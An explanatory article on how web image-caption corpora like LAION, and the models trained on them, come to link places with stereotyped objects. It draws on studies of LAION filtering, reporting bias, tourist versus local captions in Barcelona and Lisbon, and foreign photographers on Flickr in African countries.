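# How image-caption corpora such as LAION encode geographic stereotypes

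## How captioned images are collected from the web, and what co-occurrence measures

An image-caption corpus is a dataset of images, each paired with text that appeared beside it, usually on a web page. Developers use these corpora to train models that relate images to text, such as those that recognise what a photograph contains or generate a picture from a written prompt. The largest corpora hold billions of pairs. Most of the people who wrote the captions did so for purposes unrelated to machine learning, such as selling running shoes, reporting celebrity news or sharing wedding photographs.

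Many captions name a place, and some place names often appear with the same few things. A model can learn this pattern, which may result in a geographic stereotype, where a narrow set of objects, foods or scenes represents a place whatever the subject of the picture. For example, a model asked for a bus stop in Egypt might add a pyramid behind the shelter. The strength of these associations depends on who writes the captions, which captions are kept in the corpus, and how a model learns from them.

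The best-known corpus of this kind is LAION-5B, which the non-profit Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION) released in 2022. OpenAI had trained CLIP, an influential model that matches pictures with text, on 400 million pairs that it did not publish. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) set out to give outside researchers a larger, public corpus, and collected 5.85 billion pairs. LAION features heavily in research on bias because anyone with enough storage could count its captions, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for the data behind the original CLIP.

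### From web page to image-text pair

Schuhmann and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages crawled since 2008, with a new snapshot roughly every month. A snapshot from the time covered around 3 billion pages. The team searched the archive's metadata files for every HTML image tag with alt-text.

Alt-text is the text a web page supplies to describe an image in case the image cannot load. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index the page. Both uses influence what people write. Some alt-text is a careful description, some is a string of keywords meant to attract searches, and some is a product listing. The *Appendix (LAION-5B)* includes a few randomly drawn captions. One reads only "Europe, Italy". Another is "Blue Beach Umbrellas, Point Of Rocks, Crescent Beach, Siesta Key - Spiral Notebook", where the three place names refer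 to the picture on the notebook's cover.

A language-detection program called CLD3 then sorted each caption into English, another language, or no detected language when its confidence was too low. About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images in parallel. The team then removed pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with files that looked malicious, oversized or redundant.

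The last step removed about 90 per cent of the original 50 billion images, far more than all the earlier steps. The team ran each image and its alt-text through an existing CLIP model, which turns each into a list of numbers, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, a score that rises as they point in more similar directions. The team kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that DataComp, another large public corpus, used the same procedure as its main filtering step.

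This filter keeps a pair when an older model finds the caption a good match for the picture. A photograph of a famous landmark captioned with its city's name should pass easily, but an ordinary side street with the same caption gives the model much less evidence of a match. According to LAION's own datasheet, in the appendix, filtering may amplify biases already present in CLIP and on the web.

Three parts remained:

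| Part of LAION-5B | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 billion | Captions that CLD3 identified as English |
| Multilingual | 2.26 billion | Over 100 other languages, led by Russian (10.6%), French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%) |
| No detected language | 1.27 billion | Often short names of products and places |

Ten languages, mostly European and East Asian, make up 56 per cent of the multilingual part, so it is less global than its name suggests. Captions that consist of little more than a place name are liable to end up in the part with no detected language, outside the English part from which many models learn. Anyone who counts place names only in the English captions will miss them.

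LAION distributed links and alt-text without the images, so more of the images become unavailable as pages disappear. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that the corpus contains 700 million duplicate images. LAION (2024) issued a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which removes the known links to suspected child sexual abuse material and some other pairs that its safety filters caught. About 5.5 billion pairs remain, and no new ones were added.

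### What caption writers leave out

Even a perfect filter could keep only what people had written, and people tend to write about what is notable and leave out what is ordinary. This tendency is called reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) repeat a standard example from research on text, in which the words "people murder" occur together more often than "people breathe". Using these counts to estimate how often people do each activity would wrongly rank murder above breathing.

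Captions are just as selective. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) compared captions with exhaustive labels for 500 photographs and found that the average caption mentioned 2.7 of the about eight main objects in each photograph. The omissions follow a pattern that psychological research on description has also found, in which people notice typical properties but don't mention them. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) used a model that separated what a picture contains from what people mention about it, and its results were consistent with that research.

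Kamath and colleagues tested whether billions of captions make up for what individual captions leave out about spatial relations, counting, negation and time. They estimate that only about 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION's English part truly describe where one thing is in relation to another, while the single word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent. Neither larger corpora nor captions translated from other languages solved the problem, because people leave out the same kinds of information however large the collection is. When annotators were given more detailed instructions, they produced two to three times as many counts and spatial descriptions for the same photographs, so they could report the missing information but had seen no reason to.

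A related habit is markedness, in which people name what departs from an assumed default and leave the default unnamed. "Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", although most bananas that people eat are yellow, because people just call a yellow one a banana. Place names can work in the same way. Someone in Ohio who photographs a kitchen at home will probably write "kitchen", and may write "Moroccan kitchen" after a holiday in Fez. A resident of Fez has no more reason to write "Moroccan" than the Ohioan has to write "American". The default therefore depends on the writer, and people may name a place most often when something there seems different to them.

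Kamath and colleagues do not consider the banana a serious problem for models, because colours combine predictably. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same black, so a model can learn yellow from other objects and apply it to bananas. They contrast this with the word "before", since the moments before a game and before an exam look nothing alike. Country names seem more like "before" than "black". A Moroccan breakfast and a Moroccan railway station share no single visible property that a model could learn from one and apply to the other, so gaps in what captions record about a country should be harder to fill from other examples.

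### Conditional frequency, lift and pointwise mutual information

Two words, or a word and a depicted thing, co-occur when they appear in the same image-caption pair. Raw co-occurrence counts are misleading because common words co-occur with almost everything, so researchers use measures that account for each word's frequency.

The conditional frequency of a word is its share of the captions that contain another word. For tagine, a North African stew and the pot it cooks in:

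P(tagine | Morocco) = captions with both words ÷ captions with "Morocco"

Lift compares the joint frequency of two words with what chance would produce if the words were independent:

lift(a, b) = P(a and b) ÷ [P(a) × P(b)]

A lift of 1 means that the presence of one word does not change the chance of finding the other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift, so it is zero when two words occur independently, positive when they appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they do so less often.

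Suppose a corpus has 10 million captions, of which 10,000 contain "Morocco", 2,000 contain "tagine" and 500 contain both. If the two words were independent, we would expect 10,000 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 2 captions to contain both. The actual number is 250 times higher, so the lift is 250. Now suppose "bread" appears in 100,000 captions, 100 of which also contain "Morocco". We would expect 100 by chance, so the lift is 1.

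| Word (invented figures) | Captions with the word | Also with "Morocco" | Expected by chance | Conditional frequency given "Morocco" | Lift | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tagine | 2,000 | 500 | 2 | 5% | 250 | about 8 |
| bread | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 0 |

People in Morocco eat bread every day, but in these captions the word "bread" is no more common alongside "Morocco" than elsewhere, so lift shows no association between them. Because of reporting bias, captions often leave out everyday things like bread, and the mentions that do appear don't distinguish Morocco from France.

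A word can also have a high lift for a place but a low conditional frequency. In the invented corpus, 95 per cent of the captions with "Morocco" do not include the word "tagine". Lift measures how distinctive a word is for a place, while conditional frequency is the share of captions naming the place that include the word. A claim that a corpus "associates" a country with an object could refer to either measure.

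Lift is unreliable when counts are small. A misspelling that occurs once in the corpus, in a caption containing "Morocco", would have a lift of 1,000. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) calculated PMI for captions in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and kept only words that occurred more than 10,000 times, which left 21,718. Such a cut-off removes noise but could also remove the names of regional dishes. Duplicates can also inflate lift. If 400 of the 500 invented tagine captions were copies of one stock photograph, removing the spare copies would reduce the lift from 250 to about 66.

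### A country's share and its content

None of these measures gives a country's share of the corpus. In the example, 10,000 of the 10 million captions, or 0.1 per cent, contain "Morocco". If another 10,000 were added, written by the same sort of people about the same sort of things, the share would double, but one Morocco caption in twenty would still contain "tagine" and the lift would still be around 200. If the number of Morocco captions stayed the same but bus stops, dentists and school corridors replaced the tagines, the content would change a great deal while the share stayed the same.

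Collecting more pictures of a neglected country adds variety only if the new pictures differ from the existing ones. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Images Come From?* that countries with more image-caption pairs do not necessarily have more varied ones.

### How a contrastive model learns from the pairs

A contrastive model learns to score matching images and captions above mismatched ones. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. One neural network encodes the images and another encodes the captions. The training procedure compares every image in the batch with every caption, over a billion combinations, and adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the 32,768 matching pairs and lower the rest.

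In symbols, let s(x, y) be the model's scaled score for image x and caption y. For each genuine pair the training loss contains the term

−ln [ exp s(x, y) ÷ Σ exp s(x, y′) ]

where the sum runs over all captions y′ in the batch, and a mirror-image term in which the caption stays fixed and the images vary. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a proof that, with very large batches, the loss is lowest when

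s(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant

That is pointwise mutual information, here between a whole image and a whole caption. The score takes this form because the wrong captions in a batch are a random sample of the corpus. Common captions therefore often appear as wrong answers, and a model that scored them highly for every image would be penalized each time. A caption gets a high score only with images that it accompanies more often than chance would predict. If the invented counts carried over to pictures, a photograph of a tagine would raise the score of a caption containing "Morocco", but a photograph of bread would not change it.

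Real models only approximate this ideal. Training may not find the best solution, as Uesaka and colleagues note. The encodings are also too short to represent every association in a large corpus exactly. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) reviews a proof that exact representation is impossible once the table of PMI values becomes complex enough relative to the encodings' length.

Qu and Xie tested how much co-occurrence in training captions affects CLIP's accuracy. They paired objects that CLIP had to recognise with accompanying things, and had an image generator produce 200,000 scenes, each containing one of these pairs. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised the object more often when the pair had a high PMI in the training captions. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the top and bottom 5 per cent of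 PMI values. Because generated pictures might have flaws, they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75 but remained strong. Using larger models trained on the same data narrowed the accuracy gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

These experiments tested pairs of objects, not countries. But the training objective treats place names like any other words, so there is little reason to expect "Morocco" and "tagine" to behave differently from other word pairs with high lift.

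### How a text-to-image model learns from the pairs

Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, learns by a different route. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the method. A first network compresses each training image. The procedure then mixes random noise into the compressed image, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing recognisable remains, and a second network has to predict the noise with the caption as a clue. Training minimises the average of

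‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t the compressed image at noise level t, τ(y) the encoded caption, and ε_θ the network's prediction. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step under the direction of a prompt.

The caption matters most when the noise is heavy. If noise hides nearly all of the image and the caption contains "Morocco", the network minimizes its average error by shifting its prediction towards what images with such captions usually contain. It therefore learns the distribution of images given a caption, which is closer to conditional frequency than to lift. Tests with unusual prompts suggest that text-to-image models depend on familiar combinations. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that these models usually reproduce combinations present in their training data, and *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory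 Prompts* (2025) reports that they often fail when a prompt contradicts learned correlations.

A model that reproduced conditional frequencies faithfully would not be much of a stereotyper. On the invented figures, and if captions recorded their pictures accurately, it would put a tagine in one Moroccan picture out of twenty. Lift comes back in at the moment of generation, through a technique called classifier-free guidance. The model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. In idealised form, the probability of generating image x from prompt y becomes proportional to

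p(x) × [ p(x | y) ÷ p(x) ]^w

The ratio in brackets is the lift of the image given the prompt, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, tagines appear in 5 per cent of the Moroccan pictures. At w = 2, they appear in about 93 per cent, while bread, which has a lift of 1, stays at 1 per cent. Actual sampling only approximates the formula, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but guidance clearly favours what is distinctive about a prompt over what is merely common. The sample code in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the model's documentation, sets the scale at 7.5.

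The same card lists the training data as the English part of LAION-5B and subsets of it, which leaves out most captions in other languages. Later checkpoints of version 1 trained further on images that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a ready-made CLIP model that stays fixed throughout training. OpenAI trained that encoder on its own unpublished image-caption pairs. Generated pictures can therefore reflect links between places and objects in those captions, which nobody outside the company can count, as well as in LAION's.

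## Barcelona on Instagram: captions by tourists and by locals

LAION does not record who wrote each caption, so researchers cannot use it to compare how residents and visitors describe the same place. Instagram posts give a few more clues about who wrote them. *Learning from #Barcelona Instagram data what Locals and Tourists post* (Gomez, Gomez and colleagues, 2018) uses caption language to separate tourists from locals in Barcelona, which receives around 10 million tourists a year. It treats English captions as written by tourists, and Spanish and Catalan captions as written by locals.

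### Collecting and sorting the posts

The team collected about 1.3 million images, posted between September and December 2017, whose captions contained the word "Barcelona". They discarded everything from the 2,123 accounts with more than 50 posts each, because such accounts tend to be commercial or spam. They also removed repeated images, as well as any caption that had fewer than three words, named another city, or was not in English, Spanish or Catalan. About 598,000 image-caption pairs remained, 55 per cent in English, 29 per cent in Spanish and 16 per cent in Catalan. The team published them as the InstaBarcelona dataset.

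The most frequent words differed between languages. In English they included "travel", "architecture", "art" and "trip". In Spanish and Catalan they included the words for "today", "day", "thanks" and "life", along with the names of the football club and its star player at the time, Lionel Messi.

The team then counted mentions of the city's ten districts and their neighbourhoods. Ciutat Vella (the old town) and Eixample (which contains the Sagrada Família church) were mentioned most in all three languages. Their share of district mentions was much larger in English than in Spanish or Catalan, while every other district had a larger share in the local languages. The Sagrada Família accounts for most of Eixample's popularity, although the count is slightly misleading because the surrounding neighbourhood shares the church's name.

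### Which words are close to "food"

Next, the team trained a separate Word2Vec model on the captions in each language. Word2Vec represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300. During training, the model predicts a missing word from up to eight words on each side, and adjusts the numbers so that words that fit into similar gaps end up with similar lists. The team could then look up the words closest to "food" in the English model and to its translation in the other two.

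| Word looked up | English captions | Spanish captions | Catalan captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | tapas, fast food, breakfast, sangria, seafood, black rice | sushi, ham, soup, chicken, hamburger, fruit | cannelloni, omelette, bread, soup, fruit, fries |
| neighborhood | quaint, hidden, restaurants, lively, locals, Gràcia, corners | El Gòtic, tourists, citizens, park, streets, shops, people | La Ribera, citizen, "Raval not for sale", "citizen fight", street, walking |
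| El Gòtic (part of the old town) | cathedral, history, gargoyles, churches, architecture | Middle Ages, La Ribera, Carrer del Bisbe, Born market | Carrer del Bisbe, Plaça del Rei, Cathedral of the Sea, Carrer Comtal |

The English food list includes dishes and drinks that many foreigners associate with Spain, while the Spanish and Catalan lists contain everyday groceries. English captions connect a neighbourhood with its appearance and restaurants, and local captions connect it with residents and their campaigns. The word "locals" is on the English list, and "tourists" is on the Spanish one.

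For El Gòtic, English speakers use general words such as "churches", while Spanish and Catalan speakers name particular streets and squares. The English list for "beach" is also general, with "sand", "sunset" and "summer", while the Catalan list has volleyball and the names of three of the city's beaches. For El Raval, a poorer neighbourhood nearby, the English list includes two museums, and the Spanish list includes "narcopisos" (flats used for drug dealing).

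These lists show which words are close in Word2Vec, not how often people mention each thing. Closeness is neither conditional frequency nor lift, and two words can be close without ever sharing a caption if they tend to appear among the same other words. Gomez and colleagues do not report how many English or Catalan captions about food mention tapas.

Translation could also explain part of the difference. The usual Spanish word for food, "comida", can mean a meal or lunch, which might bring soup and chicken closer to it. Not everything on the local lists is ordinary, either. Catalans traditionally eat cannelloni on 26 December, and the posts include December. Reporting bias affects locals too, although they may find different things worth reporting.

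### Matching the pictures to places

To find out whether the photographs differed as well, the team trained neural networks to connect pictures with neighbourhoods, again separately for each language. They first turned each caption into 82 numbers, one for every district and neighbourhood, by adding up how close the caption's words were to each name in Word2Vec. A network then learned to produce similar numbers from the picture alone. For an image x, its own caption c and a different caption c′, training minimised

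½ max(0, 0.4 − Φ(x)·c + Φ(x)·c′)

where Φ(x) is the network's output and c and c′ stand for the captions' 82 numbers. The loss reaches zero once the image matches its own caption better than the other by at least 0.4. CLIP learns on a similar principle, but compares each image with tens of thousands of wrong captions at once.

The team kept 15 per cent of the pairs out of training and ranked those images by how well they matched a chosen neighbourhood. For La Barceloneta, the beach district, the top English results showed drinks at the beach, while the Spanish and Catalan results showed people posing. For El Born, the top English results showed bicycles, probably because many shops there rent them to tourists, while the Spanish and Catalan results showed bars and streets.

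A second set of networks could retrieve images for any word. In English, "market" mostly returned La Boqueria, a famous old market popular with tourists, while the local-language results included markets where people do their daily shopping. "Views" returned pictures from Montjuïc and Park Güell in English, and the local-language results also included pictures taken from people's homes. For "food", the English results tended to show people posing with attractive dishes or seafood. The local-language results tended to show only the food, which was more varied and often international.

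Gomez and colleagues conclude that English speakers' images vary less and concentrate on popular spots. They base this on looking at the top search results and do not measure variety across the whole collection. The top results are the pictures that best fit the query, so they may be more alike than the rest. The English collection was also more than three times the size of the Catalan one, so the search had more near-identical pictures of La Boqueria to choose from.

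El Poblenou, a former industrial area with many technology and design firms, was an exception. Posts in all three languages had similar pictures, related to design and art. Gomez and colleagues say that most English posts about El Poblenou come from foreigners who have settled there. If so, living in a place may influence what people post about it more than the language they write in. But they offer no direct evidence of where these people live, and elsewhere in the paper they interpret the area's high share of English posts as a sign of growing tourism.

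### Speakers of different languages describing the same pictures

People posting about Barcelona chose both what to photograph and what to write. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2025) compares captions that speakers of 31 languages wrote for the same 3,600 photographs, so they chose only what to write.

They translated the captions into English and used software to find mentions of visible things, which they grouped under 25 headings such as food, clothing and mountains. They also checked by hand which of these each photograph contained. They could then calculate how often people mentioned a thing when it was in the photograph.

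Speakers of every language mentioned animals, food and people in roughly two-thirds of the captions for pictures that contained them, but rarely mentioned bags, watches or jewellery. The languages differed most in how often speakers mentioned things usually found in the background, especially the sky, plants and mountains. Speakers of languages from nearby places, or from the same family, had a weak tendency to mention the same things.

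Each photograph had only a few captions per language, so a difference between two languages could come from the habits of individual writers. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English with Japanese in a larger collection of about 120,000 photographs, each with around five captions per language. Japanese speakers mentioned clothing about twice as often as English speakers did, while English speakers mentioned buildings about 1.4 times as often.

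Berger and Ponti found that speakers of most languages mentioned about as many things in pictures from places where their language is spoken as in pictures from elsewhere. Speakers of Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai mentioned more things in pictures from home. Neither result suggests that people leave out what is familiar, but the instructions told everyone to imagine describing the whole image to a visually impaired friend. People on Instagram have no such instructions and can leave out whatever they like.

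Berger and Ponti also left out cities, because they counted only things visibly present or absent in a photograph, such as furniture. Their results are therefore of little use for explaining when people name a place. But they suggest that people from different countries largely agree on the main things in a picture, so much of the contrast in Barcelona probably comes from which pictures people take and how specifically they describe them.

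Captions of the same photograph can vary in specificity. Both Indonesian captions of a photograph of dancers in Balinese costume mentioned dancers, but only one of the three Dutch captions did. The other two described people in costume, or simply an "Asian traditional costume".

### Why tourists and locals write different captions

Locals often don't need to write "Barcelona" because their readers know where they are. In *Notes on a Conversational Practice* (1972), the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff pointed out that any location has many correct descriptions. At the time of writing, his notes were on his desk, in his office, in Manhattan and in the United States. Speakers usually avoid a description that covers both themselves and the listener. In a collection of calls to the police in one American city, callers gave streets and landmarks but never named the city.

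For a Barcelona resident whose followers live nearby, as for those callers, a street name is more useful than the city's name. A tourist from Leeds probably writes for people in Leeds, who know of Barcelona but not of Carrer del Bisbe. But locals who want strangers to find their photographs have a reason to name the city. One of the most frequent words in the local captions was "igersbarcelona", a hashtag used by the city's Instagram community.

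People also name a place because being there is unusual for them. In *State of the Geotags*, Tasse, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that people who attach their location to social media posts usually do so deliberately, in places they do not often go, and mainly to communicate and to show where they have been. Attaching a location is different from writing a place name in a caption, but the motives are probably similar.

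People also describe unfamiliar objects differently from familiar ones. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared how Dutch, German and American crowd workers described the same photographs. One picture showed the back of a street organ, a large mechanical instrument, on a Dutch shopping street. All the Dutch workers identified it, while the Americans wrote about a yellow truck, a strange wooden trailer or an unusual vehicle. The paper also cites an earlier project in which Japanese workers captioning mostly Western photographs used "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the organisers changed the instructions to prevent it.

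But even when a scene is novel to a writer, they have to know where the picture was taken to name the place. None of the Americans called the street organ Dutch. For a photograph of the Tuileries Garden in Paris, three Dutch workers mentioned the location or a monument there, and one of them named the garden. None of the German or American workers did, and one American thought the photograph showed the Washington Monument. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that Europeans are more likely to have visited the garden. The researchers picked these examples after looking through the pictures, and they present their explanations as untested hypotheses.

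Tourists know the names of the city and its famous sights, and they have reason to name the city because they find it unusual and their readers are somewhere else. They are less likely to know the names of ordinary streets, which would explain why their captions use words like "churches" and "history" where local captions use street names.

### What happens when researchers select photographs by place name

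These differences matter when photographs are collected by searching for a city's name, or when a model learns what the name means from captions that contain it. Suppose tourists and locals each post 1,000 photographs of a city. Tourists name the city in 80 per cent of their captions and locals in 10 per cent. A famous dish appears in 20 per cent of the tourists' photographs and 5 per cent of the locals'. Within each group, photographs of the dish are as likely as any others to have the city's name in the caption.

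| Invented figures | All photographs | Photographs with the dish | Captions naming the city | Captions naming the city, with the dish in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Locals | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Both | 2,000 | 250 (12.5%) | 900 | 165 (18.3%) |

The dish appears in 12.5 per cent of all the photographs, but in 18.3 per cent of those whose captions name the city. Every caption is accurate, and within each group the dish is no more common in photographs whose captions name the city than in the rest. The figure rises because tourists, who photograph the dish more often than locals do, took only half of the photographs but wrote 89 per cent of the captions that name the city.

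In general, if n is the number of photographs each group posts, r the proportion in which it names the city, and d the proportion that contain the dish, then among captions naming the city the dish's share is

(n_T r_T d_T + n_L r_L d_L) ÷ (n_T r_T + n_L r_L)

where T stands for tourists and L for locals. If both groups named the city equally often, r would cancel out and selecting by name would not distort anything.

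Adding photographs by locals helps only a little, because most of their captions would not mention the city. If locals posted 2,000 photographs instead of 1,000, the dish's share of all photographs would fall from 12.5 to 10 per cent, but its share of photographs captioned with the city's name would fall only from 18.3 to 17 per cent.

The distortion is larger if people are more likely to name the city when the dish is in the picture. Suppose tourists still name the city in 80 per cent of their captions overall, but in 95 per cent of their captions for pictures of the dish. The dish then appears in 21.7 per cent of the photographs whose captions name the city, which is higher than its share of either group's photographs.

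The gap between 80 and 10 per cent is invented, and the real one may be much smaller. Yubero, Condeço-Melhorado and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing spatial and content analysis of residents and tourists*, read 3,736 tweets sent from Alfama, a historic neighbourhood of Lisbon. They selected tweets by coordinates, so the sample included ones that named no place. About 86 per cent of the tourists' tweets named a place of some kind, compared with 71 per cent of the residents'. At those rates, the dish in the example would appear in 13.2 per cent of the photographs whose captions name a place, only slightly more than its true share of 12.5 per cent.

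The gap was wider for the city's name. Yubero and colleagues labelled each tweet with the most specific place it mentioned, which was just Lisbon for 17 per cent of the tourists' tweets and 6 per cent of the residents'. At these rates, the dish would appear in 15.9 per cent of the selected photographs. The rates leave out tweets that named both Lisbon and Alfama. The residents had also chosen to attach their coordinates, so they may have been keener than most to mention where they were.

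*Exploring place through user-generated content* (2010) analysed Flickr photographs with coordinates attached and found that 70 per cent had tags naming specific places, most often cities. Nobody has measured how often tourists and locals in Barcelona name the city on Instagram, so the size of the distortion there is unknown.

### How far the Barcelona results can be trusted

InstaBarcelona contains only captions with the word "Barcelona", so it lacks the posts needed to establish how much locals' and tourists' captions differ. It excludes, for example, a photo of lunch captioned only "lunch". The locals in the dataset had some reason to name their own city, and their captions may resemble tourists' captions more than the missing ones would. The real difference between the groups could therefore be larger than the one the team found.

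Language is also a poor guide to who is a tourist. Visitors from Madrid or Mexico count as locals if they write in Spanish, and French or German visitors who write in their own languages are left out. A Spanish caption with "Barcelona" and "Messi" could come from a football fan in Buenos Aires who has never been to the city. Some posts seem to be about the Barcelona in Venezuela, since the team had to remove words related to that city from its frequency lists. Mixing up the groups would usually make them look more alike.

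Gomez and colleagues say their results prove that English captions come mainly from tourists. The results are consistent with this, but locals who write in English for foreign followers might also prefer tapas to soup. Knowing where users live would help separate the two explanations. Studies of Flickr photographs of African countries, for example, use the home locations people give in their profiles.

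Yubero and colleagues worked out where each person lived from the places they usually tweeted from, and still found differences between tourists' and residents' tweets. Trips and visits made up 19 per cent of the topics in tourists' tweets and 4 per cent in residents' tweets. Architecture and landscape made up 22 per cent for tourists and 11 per cent for residents. But fado, the traditional music Lisbon is known for, was more common among residents, at 11 per cent compared with 6 per cent for tourists.

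Some residents also posted to promote businesses and events. Such publicity made up 31 per cent of the topics in residents' tweets and less than 1 per cent of those in tourists' tweets. InstaBarcelona probably contains less of it because the team removed the most active accounts.

LAION has no such rule, and much of its alt-text comes from businesses. A Barcelona restaurant owner who writes English alt-text for a photograph of paella is a local writing for the same readers as a travel blogger, but sorting captions by language would count the owner as a tourist. LAION's captions also come from all over the web, whereas the Barcelona study covers one city on one platform over four months.

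## Flickr photographs of African countries: who took them

Flickr, a photo-sharing website, is a major source of training images, including all the photographs in COCO, a widely used captioned collection. Many Flickr users give a home location in their profiles, which usually identifies visitors better than the language of a caption does. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) analysed 1.5 million Flickr photographs to see how well they represent African countries, and found that foreigners had taken most of the pictures whose photographers they checked.

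### Searching for photographs by country name

The team searched Flickr twice for each of 54 African countries, once for the country's name and once for the name followed by "people". The second search imitated the way COCO's creators searched for "person". The results covered the 18 years to February 2022. The team kept only geotagged images, which have coordinates showing where the photographer took them, and this removed most of the results. For example, only 14 per cent of the images found for Sierra Leone and 7 per cent for Rwanda had coordinates.

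For comparison, the team ran the same searches for four richer European countries with similar populations. Searching by name alone, they found 129,518 geotagged images for Switzerland and 7,303 for Sierra Leone, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Finland had 41 times as many as the Central African Republic, Slovenia 17 times as many as Lesotho, and Cyprus 15 times as many as Djibouti.

Missing coordinates explain part of the gap. Switzerland had about 10 times as many images as Sierra Leone overall. Among images with coordinates, the ratio was 18, because 24 per cent of the Swiss images had them, compared with 14 per cent of the Sierra Leonean ones.

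These counts also include pictures taken in other countries. Of the geotagged images the team found by searching for "Chad", 55 per cent came from the United States, where Chad is a man's name, and only 5 per cent from Chad. "Guinea" returned more pictures from Papua New Guinea than from anywhere else. Other names worked better, with about two-thirds of the images for "Sierra Leone" and 93 per cent of those for "Tanzania" coming from the country named. LAION's captions have no coordinates, so anyone who counts the word "Chad" in them could unknowingly include many pictures of American men with that name.

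Even the pictures from the right country often came from a few famous places. In Zimbabwe, 44 per cent of the images came from Victoria Falls, a small town beside the waterfall. In Rwanda, 37 per cent came from Musanze, near the national park where tourists go to see gorillas. In Morocco, more images came from Marrakesh than from any other city, including the capital, Rabat. In Eritrea, Djibouti and Liberia, however, more than half of the images came from the capital.

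### Local and foreign photographers

To find out who took the pictures, Naggita and colleagues sampled 2,000 geotagged images for each of the eight matched countries. They compared the coordinates of each image with the home location in the photographer's profile, and reported the difference between foreigners' and locals' images as a percentage of the locals':

difference = (F − L) ÷ L

where F is the number of images by foreigners and L the number by locals. For Sierra Leone the difference was +169 per cent, so there were 269 images by foreigners for every 100 by locals. Foreigners therefore took 269 out of every 369, or about 73 per cent. For Switzerland it was −31 per cent, or 69 images by foreigners for every 100 by locals.

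| Country | Difference | Foreigners' images per 100 by locals | Foreigners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | +335% | 435 | 81% |
| Central African Republic | +272% | 372 | 79% |
| Sierra Leone | +169% | 269 | 73% |
| Switzerland | −31% | 69 | 41% |
| Cyprus | −49% | 51 | 34% |
| Finland | −49% | 51 | 34% |

The figures suggest that foreigners take most of the pictures in African countries and locals take most of them in European ones, but the samples came mainly from Flickr's early years. Most of the sampled Swiss images were from 2004 to 2006, even though Flickr had more geotagged Swiss images from 2020 to 2022 than from any other two-year period. When the team repeated the comparison with all the geotagged images, foreigners' pictures outnumbered locals' in both countries, by 39 per cent in Switzerland and 329 per cent in Sierra Leone, which means that foreigners took about 58 per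 cent of the Swiss pictures and 81 per cent of the Sierra Leonean ones.

Based on these shares and the total number of images, Sierra Leone has far fewer pictures than Switzerland, and the gap is much wider for pictures by residents than for pictures by foreigners. Foreigners took roughly 13 times as many pictures of Switzerland as of Sierra Leone, while Swiss residents took roughly 39 times as many pictures of their country as Sierra Leone's residents took of theirs.

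The figure for the Central African Republic is less reliable than the others. Only 1,125 of the geotagged images found by searching for its name came from the country, so a sample of 2,000 must have included hundreds from elsewhere.

Searching by name and requiring coordinates probably both favour visitors, who tend to have more reason than residents to name a place or attach their location. If these requirements made a visitor's picture twice as likely as a resident's to be collected, the ratio of visitors' to residents' pictures among all photographs of Sierra Leone would be about 2.1 to 1, instead of the 4.3 to 1 in the collection. In Switzerland it would be 0.7 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1, with residents in the majority. The ratio would still be three times higher in Sierra Leone. A model trained on pictures collected this way would learn from the selected ones, in which visitors have a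 larger share than they do among all photographs.

### How reliable home locations are

Profiles can be out of date, and they reveal little about a person's background. Someone who emigrated from Sierra Leone to London counts as a foreigner when photographing relatives in Freetown. *Defining and Predicting the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information* (Kariryaa, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) compared where 132 surveyed American Twitter users lived with what their accounts suggested. Profiles that named a place were at least as accurate as methods based on where the person posted. But some profiles named only a state, and others had phrases such as "in the studio".

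The share of photographs counted as local also depends heavily on how a local is defined. In *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) could match only 31 per cent of Flickr users in the United States to a county from their profiles. By this method, 41 per cent of the photographs were local. When they instead counted people as local wherever they had posted pictures at least ten days apart, the figure was 78 per cent. Profiles should work better for countries than for counties, because an entry such as "Florida" identifies the country but not the county.

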